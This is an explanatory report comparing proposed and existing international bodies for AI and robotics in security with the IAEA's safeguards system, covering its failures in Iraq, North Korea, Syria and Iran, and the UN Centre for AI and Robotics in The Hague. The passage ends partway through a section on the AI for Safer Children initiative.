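# International bodies for AI and robotics in security, compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency

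## What international bodies can be empowered to do

International bodies for AI and robotics in security are organisations through which states study, regulate or inspect software and machines that police forces, armies and criminals can all use. A handful exist, and researchers, companies and officials have proposed others. They range from offices that train police to inspectorates whose staff may enter military sites at short notice. At the training end, the UN's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague produced a toolkit for law enforcement with INTERPOL, using European Union money, according to the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), in *The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI)*. An inspectorate with short-notice access exists for chemical weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants,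 but inspectorates for AI have so far only been proposed.

### Five functions, from research to enforcement

The least intrusive work an international body can do is research and training. It studies a problem and then gives national authorities courses, advice and tools, which the UN calls capacity-building. Governments can ignore advice they dislike. UNICRI, the parent institute of the centre in The Hague, has done this work since 1968 on subjects from organised crime to terrorism. It also runs master's degrees, including one on transnational crime that had finished its eighteenth edition by June 2025 (UNICRI, 2025).

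Scientific assessment requires a little more of governments, because they have to endorse the findings. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. State representatives and scientists review the key documents line by line, and any amendment has to be consistent with the underlying scientific report.

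Standard-setting means writing rules that states then put into their own law. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does this for air travel and also monitors whether governments have adopted good practice. ICAO owes part of its influence to individual states, which, as Ho and colleagues point out, close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification.

Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreed rule, using methods that party does not control. A form that a state fills in about itself is only reporting, however detailed it is. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can go much further than reporting. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares it with four other security arrangements and describes its strongest tool, the challenge inspection. Any member that suspects another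 of breaking the rules can request one. The accused state cannot refuse, inspectors can start within 12 hours of notice, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no such verification system. The Soviet Union, a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees until 1991, and Western governments learned its extent from two defectors. Wasil and colleagues conclude from this contrast that verification is essential. Their argument is strong, but it does not prove that inspectors would have found the Soviet laboratories. When the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention in 2001, its ambassador objected that a country could still hide prohibited work at sites it did not have to declare.

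Enforcement, the most intrusive function, means penalizing a state that breaks a rule or forcing it to stop. The UN Security Council is the main enforcer on international security matters.

The *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) lists 15 tasks and the time needed to set up each. It allows six to twelve months for scientific assessment, one to two years for capacity-building and standards, and three years each for verification and enforcement. No international body yet does verification or enforcement for AI.

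### Where a body's powers come from

An international body's powers depend on the legal instrument behind it. Under a treaty, states accept obligations and then ratify them, confirming through their own constitutional procedures that they are bound. The OPCW has the right to inspect its 193 members because each agreed to admit inspectors when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a treaty provides only what its drafters put into it. The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 parties, yet its standing secretariat is a support unit of three people.

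A resolution is quicker to obtain than a treaty but gives a body weaker powers. Under the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, can set up subsidiary bodies but can only make recommendations to states. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a smaller UN organ, has similar limits. It created UNICRI without any state having to ratify anything. ECOSOC asked for a trust fund for crime prevention in 1965, the institute opened in 1968, and ECOSOC's *Statute of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (1989) made its governance more permanent. An office founded this way can advise, convene meetings and publish, but its parent organ cannot give it the right to enter a state's facilities because the organ has no such right itself.

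The Wassenaar Arrangement, which a group of exporting states set up in 1996, is a voluntary agreement on controlling sales of arms and sensitive technology. Its members agree by consensus on two lists of goods, and each decides for itself how to apply them. The arrangement has no inspections and no procedure for expelling a member. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used its membership to block updates to the lists, so that other governments have had to impose controls outside the arrangement.

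*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, summarises feedback from governments, companies and civil society on monitoring, verification and enforcement. According to that feedback, treaty obligations would have to come first, and nobody had yet made the case for giving an institution these functions over AI as a technology.

### Who can enforce, and who pays

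The IAEA cannot punish a state. Its governing board can report to the Security Council that a state has broken its obligations, which is called a non-compliance referral, and the Council then decides how to respond. The OPCW can suspend a member's privileges, as it did with Syria in 2021, and can recommend sanctions, but it also depends on the Council for compulsory measures.

The UN Security Council has broad formal powers. Every UN member must carry out its decisions. It may order states to cut trade, transport and diplomatic links, and it may authorise force where those measures fall short. But a substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

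On 17 September 2026, for example, China and Russia vetoed a US proposal in the UN Security Council to extend for a year the panel of experts that monitors UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour, two more than the minimum, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). China and Russia hold that the sanctions lapsed in October 2025, while Britain holds that they still bind every UN member. The Council's committee on those sanctions had no chair at the time and could do no work.

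The General Assembly took up the veto on Iran on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Since 2022 the Assembly has required itself to meet within ten working days of any veto, but it cannot overturn one. The Iran veto was not unusual. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) counted seven vetoed drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Such counts understate the veto's influence because they leave out the "pocket veto", in which governments drop or dilute a draft when they expect a permanent member to block it.

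An AI agency that sent its findings to the UN Security Council would face this problem immediately, because the United States and China, which Wasil and colleagues describe as the two leading AI powers, can each veto sanctions against themselves.

Funding also limits what a body can do. The General Assembly divides the UN's regular expenses among all members as assessed dues, and a member that owes two full years' dues can lose its Assembly vote. Extrabudgetary funding, by contrast, is given voluntarily by governments and other donors. UNICRI depends on it entirely, and its director called the institute an "exclusively voluntary funded entity". In June 2025, ECOSOC welcomed UNICRI's work and appealed to member states to contribute (UNICRI, 2025). The UN's AI advisory body also ran on donor money. Voluntary funding lets an office start without a budget dispute among 193 governments, but donors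 can choose which projects to fund and stop paying when their priorities change.

### Dual-use technology, training compute and chips

Arms-control specialists call a technology dual-use if it has both civilian and military or criminal uses. The Wassenaar lists include radio equipment and lasers for this reason. AI and robotics are also dual-use. A drone that surveys crops can carry an explosive, and Ho and colleagues cite work in which the kind of AI that helps find medicines identified dangerous chemicals instead.

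The nuclear comparison starts from this shared feature, but critics think the feature proves little. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sets out the usual objections. These are that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the development. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

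Because software is hard to find and count, most proposals for inspection start from the hardware and the computing work it does. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that developers use to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers on very large amounts of data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators favour this measure: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, exporters can deny a buyer the necessary chips, and operations can be counted. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold, the amount above which a rule applies, at 10²⁵ operations, though for now regulators rely on figures reported by developers.

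Chips here are the specialised processors that perform those operations, many of them working together in a data centre. The industry that makes them is concentrated in a few countries, which is why the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could restrict China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that produce them. Ansari warns that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter.

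### Four models from 2023

Much of the current vocabulary for an international AI body comes from the paper by Ho and colleagues. They listed eight functions, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and grouped them into four hypothetical institutions. Most of these concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

| Proposed body | Task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
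|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | IPCC | Thin research base; political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | ICAO, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force (rules against money laundering) | Slow standard-setting; getting states to join; deciding which systems to cover |
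| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi (a vaccine partnership), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct technical safety research on a large scale | CERN (particle physics), ITER (nuclear fusion) | Access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from the companies |

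People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually have something like the Governance Organization in mind, but Ho and colleagues left its powers open. The mildest form of monitoring would be self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A stronger form would examine whether national regulators do their job, which is roughly what ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force do. The strongest would have inspectors look for large data centres and enter them. Ho and colleagues warn that agreement gets harder as monitoring gets more intrusive. To encourage states to join, the organisation could make access to AI technology or computing power conditional on membership.

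The paper offers a set of options and does not claim that its grouping is the best one. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that a Governance Organization would oversee. This does not discredit the analysis, but it may affect how governments outside the industry's home countries receive it.

### Scope, verification and legitimacy

A police-training office and a weapons inspectorate have little in common, but it is possible to ask the same things of both.

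A body's scope is the range of technologies and uses it covers, and whose conduct it covers, such as that of states, companies or armies. Wide scope causes little difficulty for a body with no powers, but it is a serious problem for one that makes binding rules, because billions of people already use AI and most of those uses need no international oversight. Ho and colleagues propose that a Governance Organization concentrate on advanced systems that pose global risks. They concede that this limit is difficult to maintain, because a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next.

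Verification measures how much a body can establish without relying on the word of the party being checked. It requires a legal right to inspect and a technique that can provide an answer. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has both for chemicals. For AI, the legal right does not exist, and the techniques vary in maturity. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as chips that track how much computation they perform, are the least mature.

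Legitimacy here means the grounds on which states, companies and publics accept a body's authority. It depends on whether those subject to the body consented to it and are represented in it, whether it is independent of the parties it judges, and who funds it. The UN's advisers measured representation in seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. They found that Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. The advisers concluded that AI governance must be global to be effective. But large bodies set standards slowly. Ho and colleagues observe that a smaller group of aligned countries can decide faster, though it may then find it harder to enlist the others.

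## How the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, and where it has failed

The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna is the inspectorate that proposals for AI cite most often. It grew out of a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in which US President Dwight Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. Governments agreed on a statute in October 1956, and the agency opened the following year. It never became a major supplier of uranium, but the statute also let it check that material and equipment meant for civilian use stayed in civilian use. These checks became its main work in security.

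At first the agency inspected only particular items, such as a reactor whose seller had insisted on it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, extended inspection to whole countries. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to place their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, a system of declarations, accounting and inspections meant to detect diversion to weapons. In return, they may develop civilian nuclear technology with help from countries that already have it, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate on disarmament.

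The agency gives governments a reason to let inspectors in by helping developing countries use nuclear technology in medicine, agriculture and industry, and by advising on reactor safety. Fear of nuclear weapons also made governments more willing to accept inspections. As Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, the attacks on Japan in 1945 had made the danger obvious before the agency was designed, whereas AI experts in 2024 were still debating whether and how a comparable threat would arise.

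### Accounting for declared material

Safeguards begin with a state listing all its nuclear material and giving the agency the design of each plant that will hold any. Operators record what enters and leaves, a national authority collects the records, and the agency receives regular reports. Inspectors then have to establish whether the recorded material is actually there.

Inspectors care most about enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power stations and to roughly 90 percent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it.

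The agency's unit of concern is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* that this amount differs from the critical mass because it allows for losses in processing. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Critics have long thought these amounts too large, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, and within a year if it would need further enrichment.

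Material accountancy means comparing declared stocks and flows with what inspectors measure. Take an invented plant that starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 310 kg. Its books should show 110 kg at the end of the year. The operator measures the stock, inspectors check a sample of the measurements, and the total comes to 108 kg:

120 + 300 − 310 − 108 = 2 kg

Inspectors call those 2 kg, a quarter of a significant quantity, "material unaccounted for". The gap may well have an innocent explanation, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every instrument has some error. If the combined error is about 3 kg, or 1 percent of the year's receipts, a 2 kg gap is not evidence of theft.

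Measurement error matters much more at a large plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1 percent error there would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accountancy works best where material comes in pieces that inspectors can count, such as an ordinary reactor's fuel assemblies, and worst where it flows through a plant as liquid or powder.

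For that reason the agency also watches the material between measurements. An inspector closes a container with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace, and cameras in tamper-resistant housings record who approaches it. As long as the seals and recordings are intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. They call this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to re-establish the inventory.

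The agency negotiates the terms of routine inspections with each state, and these terms largely confine inspectors to agreed points in declared plants. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The verifications average about two per location, but inspectors visit a plant that handles plutonium far more often than a small laboratory.

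### Looking for undeclared activity

Even perfect accounts of a state's declared nuclear material will not reveal a second, secret plant. The agency has always had one tool for finding such plants, the special inspection, which it can request when it is not satisfied with the information a state provides. A special inspection can go beyond the agreed points and, in principle, to undeclared sites. The Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, can declare the matter urgent and tell the state to comply. But inspectors cannot force their way in, and the agency has almost never used special inspections.

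Environmental sampling has proved more useful. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloth, and laboratories search the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show how far someone enriched the uranium. The particles are hard to remove completely, so inspectors can find evidence in a building years after the work there has stopped. The agency collected nearly 1,000 samples of various kinds in 2025 and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua.

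The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved as a model text in 1997, expanded what states declare and where inspectors can go. A state that adopts it also reports its uranium mines, factories for enrichment equipment and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they already are.

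The protocol is optional, and it changes what the agency can conclude. At the end of 2024, 137 states had one in force together with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, according to an IAEA summary that Energy Jobline (2025) reposted. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still checking for undeclared activities. It drew the same narrower conclusion for 31 states without a protocol, so a clean report on a country may cover only its declared material.

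### Arsenals and exempt states

Safeguards protect civilian nuclear material against diversion but do not cover arsenals. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspection only at civilian facilities they choose to list. The agency selects some of these facilities, and the state may later withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and the agency inspects only particular facilities and materials there. A state without nuclear weapons may also take material out of ordinary safeguards to fuel a submarine, under an arrangement with the agency.

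Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia verified cuts to their long-range arsenals by inspecting each other's bases, exchanging data and agreeing not to interfere with each other's satellites. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the latest treaty, New START, in February 2023, and the United States then revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. A two-party system can therefore stop as soon as one party no longer wants to take part.

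Under this exemption, the IAEA inspects the countries with the most advanced nuclear weapons least. An AI agency on the same terms would leave out the military programmes of the states that lead in AI.

### The Board, its money and its findings

The agency has more than 180 member states and a Board with 35 seats. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The Board chooses the director general by a two-thirds majority, and the General Conference must approve the choice.

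Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board can then find by simple majority that a state has broken its obligations, and no member has a veto. It calls on the state to remedy the breach and refers the case to the UN Security Council. The only penalties the agency itself can impose are withdrawing technical help and suspending membership privileges.

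An inspectorate funded by assessed dues still depends on its richest members. The United States and China together account for 45 percent of the dues that fund the agency's regular budget, roughly $250 million, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). This implies a total of about $550 million. Both countries have increasingly paid late, and in June 2026 Grossi reported that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon.

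The Korea Times reports that the agency has about 800 inspectors. If they shared 14,000 days in the field each year, each would average fewer than 18, so the count probably includes analysts and technicians who seldom travel. Even 800 people is a small staff for a system that covers about 190 countries.

### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Iraq exposed the weakness of checking only what a state declares. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha without finding a violation. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that Iraq had not declared. In August 1990 Iraq had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards, planning to act between inspections,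 but the war interrupted it. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991. The agency later adopted environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol in response to this failure.

The agency did better at detection in North Korea. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and so might have a hidden stock. The agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. The Board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993, but the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate.

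A 1994 deal with the United States froze the North Korean plants under IAEA monitoring, but it collapsed in 2002. That December, North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, 13 years after inspectors had found the discrepancy.

Syria's case took the longest to resolve, and Syria restricted the agency's access for most of two decades. Israel bombed a building at Deir ez-Zor in 2007, and American officials said the next year that it had been a secret reactor. In 2011 the agency judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Its Board of Governors then found Syria in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

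After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024, the new authorities opened the files. Inspectors have since found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly reactor fuel, and confirmed that the building was an unfinished reactor, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026). The Board closed the case without objection on 9 September 2026. The agency counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so Syria had hidden about seven significant quantities. The 2011 judgment was right, but the dispute ended because of a change of government that had little to do with inspectors.

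Inspectors detected signs of the main violation through their own measurements in only one of these three countries, North Korea. Iraq's violation came to light because of a war, and Israel found and destroyed the Syrian reactor before the agency had seen it.

### Iran

Outsiders also exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, which an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed in 2002. Inspectors went in and found breaches, and in 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. This time the Council acted on the referral. It ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions, as the Arms Control Association recounts in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

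In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted extensive inspection and a 3.67 percent cap on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It began to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally in January 2016. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Inspectors confirmed that Iran initially kept to the limits, but it then gradually abandoned them. Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025).

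On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the bombing. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. They had been due to visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, which Iran had declared only the day before. No inspector has entered the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

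Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, this contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities of 25 kg each. This is the calculation behind the figure of ten weapons in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The uranium would need further enrichment before it could be used in those weapons. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it has been unable to check.

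Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to a later report by the IAEA (2026). A new war broke out at the end of that month. In June the agency's Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium, and on 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board had not referred Iran to the Council in 20 years.

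In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action. They soon did, with the September veto on the sanctions experts. The Council still heard Grossi on 27 October. Russia and China voted against the agenda for that meeting, but it passed by 11 votes to 2 because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

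As of late November 2026, inspectors have had no access to Iran's declared facilities since the new war began, except for the Bushehr power station. In mid-November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Continuity of knowledge has been broken for about 18 months, so nobody outside Iran can account for the uranium, but the agency's wording does not accuse Iran of diverting it. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return gradually and says that this need not wait for a political agreement.

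According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors would get no access until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, and suggested that the inspectors probably wanted to assess how well American weapons had worked. Iran, Russia and China argue that full inspections can resume only after hostilities and threats end. The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom reply that no state may suspend a safeguards agreement on its own, as Israel National News reported in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

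Iran's complaint has some merit, since the bombs fell on plants that the agency had been inspecting, and the agency accepts that the situation is unprecedented. But the complaint does not explain why Iran has also closed sites that nobody bombed. Other governments will have noticed both the attacks and the closures. A state that expects an attack has less reason to tell inspectors where its most valuable facilities are.

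### Detection without enforcement

Wasil concludes from such cases that an inspectorate supplies information and powerful states decide what to do with it. Iran came under pressure after 2006 because the major powers acted together, and the 2015 deal weakened when one of them changed its position. Wasil still thinks inspection is worthwhile because a trusted body can brief all sides in a crisis. But compliance changes with politics, so Wasil advises against designing an AI agreement to last forever. The agreement should instead allow time for research on how to control advanced systems.

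Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, reached a similar view during the bombing of Iran. He writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that such an agency needs access and credibility, and that the IAEA arguably had both. Hardly anyone disputed its main findings, but war still broke out. Brundage favours an IAEA for AI but thinks it would not be enough by itself, because it could not settle what to do about a state that rejects the rules.

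Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can detect large-scale enrichment much more easily than a decision to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that decision. The 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away from a bomb to leave time for negotiation if Iran changed course. Brundage thinks the crisis might not have happened if the deal had survived. With AI, the warning time could be far shorter, perhaps minutes for some changes to a system. Whether inspectors could detect such changes at all is a separate technical question.

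Defenders of the agency call it remarkably successful, judging it by how few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, and four of those never joined the NPT or have announced their withdrawal from it. South Africa gave up its six weapons, joined the treaty in 1991 and let inspectors reconstruct the history of its programme. In March 2003 the agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. It was right, but the United States invaded Iraq that month anyway.

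Brundage adds that no accident on the scale of Chernobyl has happened since 1986 and that no terrorists have obtained a nuclear weapon. The first claim is debatable because the 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top rating on the international scale, though it released much less radioactive material.

It is hard to establish how much of this restraint is due to the agency. Many countries that could have built a bomb had an American security guarantee, and others decided a bomb was not worth building. Safeguards probably do have some effect, despite the cases of Iran and North Korea. Most states under inspection have never given the Board a reason to vote on them, and both North Korea and Iraq had to plan around the inspectors. The record supports the fairly modest claim that inspection makes cheating slower and riskier and gives other governments facts they can act on if they agree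 to.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague, followed the IAEA's design, but its treaty, in force since 1997, makes no exception for great powers, a difference that matters for AI. The United States and Russia had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed.

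The other difference is its reach into private industry. The treaty sorts chemicals into lists by danger and commercial use, and companies that handle listed chemicals above set amounts must report them. Each member state must set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and pass laws that bind its companies. Inspectors can enter a commercial plant to check that it makes what its owner declared, and the treaty has rules to protect trade secrets. Since private companies develop most advanced AI, the treaty is in some ways a closer precedent than the nuclear one.

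Companies are represented only through their governments. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 member states. Each region has a fixed number of seats, some of which are reserved for the countries with the largest chemical industries. Most of the council's decisions need a two-thirds majority.

The OPCW has the same trouble with enforcement as the IAEA. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, and Russia shielded it in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW opened no formal investigation because it considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated", as Wasil and colleagues report. No government used the challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that requests one risks a diplomatic quarrel, and embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

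The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and relies on self-reporting. Since 1987 its parties have had an annual form for listing their high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Nuclear-style accounting would be little help even if governments wanted it, because a few bacteria can grow into a dangerous stock within days. Inspectors would therefore have no equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium to look for.

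## The UN Centre for AI and Robotics in The Hague

The UN Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics is based in The Hague, as are the chemical weapons inspectors, but it has no inspectors. It studies how criminals and police forces use AI, and it trains investigators and judges. The Centre is part of the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), which has a mandate from ECOSOC and is funded by donors.

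### How a crime institute came to AI

UNICRI opened in Rome in 1968 as the United Nations Social Defence Research Institute. "Social defence" was the UN's term for preventing crime and treating offenders. The institute took its present name under its 1989 statute, which ECOSOC adopted partly to fit its terms of reference to the needs of developing countries. Its headquarters are now in Turin.

The institute is autonomous within the UN, in practice through its own Board of Trustees. The board approves the work programme and the budget and evaluates projects, according to UNICRI's *Governing Body*. Seven of the trustees serve in a personal capacity, for up to two terms of five years. The Secretary-General nominates them, the UN's crime commission (a committee of member states) selects them, and ECOSOC endorses the choice. Four others serve because of the office they hold: the institute's director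 and representatives of the Secretary-General, the UN Development Programme and Italy.

UNICRI dates its AI and robotics programme to 2015, but *UNICRI Establishes the first United Nations Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017), from the HSD Foundation, a Dutch network of security companies and public bodies, gives 2014. The programme began with meetings about international security. UNICRI held one at the General Assembly in October 2015, and a month later it raised the subject at the annual conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members. It then held a training course for journalists in 2016 at Clingendael, a Dutch foreign-policy institute, and a workshop for media and security professionals at the University of Cambridge in February 2017.

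Cindy Smith, then UNICRI's director, announced the centre at the General Assembly on 29 September 2016 as the first of its kind in the UN system. A year later, Smith and Johan van der Werff, the Dutch ambassador to the international organisations in The Hague, signed the host country agreement, the contract that lets an international office operate on a state's territory. The Dutch foreign ministry and the city of The Hague supported the centre. The city already hosted international courts and the chemical weapons inspectorate, and HSD Foundation welcomed the centre as an addition to the city's standing as a "City of Peace, Justice & Security".

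### A narrower mandate

The centre that Smith described in 2016 was meant to help governments and others understand the benefits and risks of AI and robotics and start discussing solutions. UNICRI planned a risk assessment, workshops for policymakers, expert meetings and exchanges of technology for economic development. According to HSD Foundation's account of the 2017 agreement, the centre would also monitor global developments, build an international network and contribute to policy. The foundation lists health, energy, economic inequality, security and stability among the areas that the technology would affect.

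The centre's current description is much narrower. According to UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the centre looks at AI "from the perspective of crime prevention, criminal justice and the rule of law". It works with police, courts and prisons, and is concerned with how these institutions can use AI responsibly and how criminals, or officials without proper safeguards, might misuse it. Its listed priorities no longer include monitoring the whole field for threats to international stability.

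UNICRI did not need a new legal basis for this change, because its mandate had always been crime and it sets its activities according to the priorities of the UN crime commission. The original ambition was harder to justify, since a crime research institute has no obvious authority to advise governments on economic inequality or the balance of power. The narrower centre also has a clearer audience. A small office can help a police chief decide whether to buy face-matching software, for example.

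The centre mostly teaches and advises people in criminal justice, so early descriptions of it as the UN's early-warning post for dangerous AI are a poor guide to its current work.

### The police toolkit

The centre's most general product is the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement, a set of guides, exercises and questionnaires that it wrote with INTERPOL. GFCE describes the toolkit as practical resources for every use of AI by police, at every stage of a system's life.

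Suppose a police force wants software that searches camera footage for the faces of missing people. It would start with a questionnaire on its readiness, and might find that nobody on staff can test the supplier's claims. Officers would then apply the toolkit's principles to the purchase: lawfulness, minimising harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. Under fairness, they should ask whether the software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. Under human autonomy, they should decide who reviews a match before anyone acts on it. A second questionnaire asks them to estimate how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do, so they can deal with the worst first. They can repeat the exercise once the software is in use.

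A small force without its own lawyers or data scientists may find this useful. It gives officers questions to ask a salesperson and leaves a written record that a court or parliament could later request.

But the police force assesses itself. It can score itself generously, or buy the software despite a bad result, and neither UNICRI nor INTERPOL can stop it. It can also keep its completed questionnaires private, because no inspector will ask to see them.

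### AI for Safer Children

The centre's largest training effort is AI for Safer Children, an initiative against child sexual abuse that it runs with the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The initiative offers investigators courses and a website, the Global Hub, where they can learn which AI tools exist and what each does.

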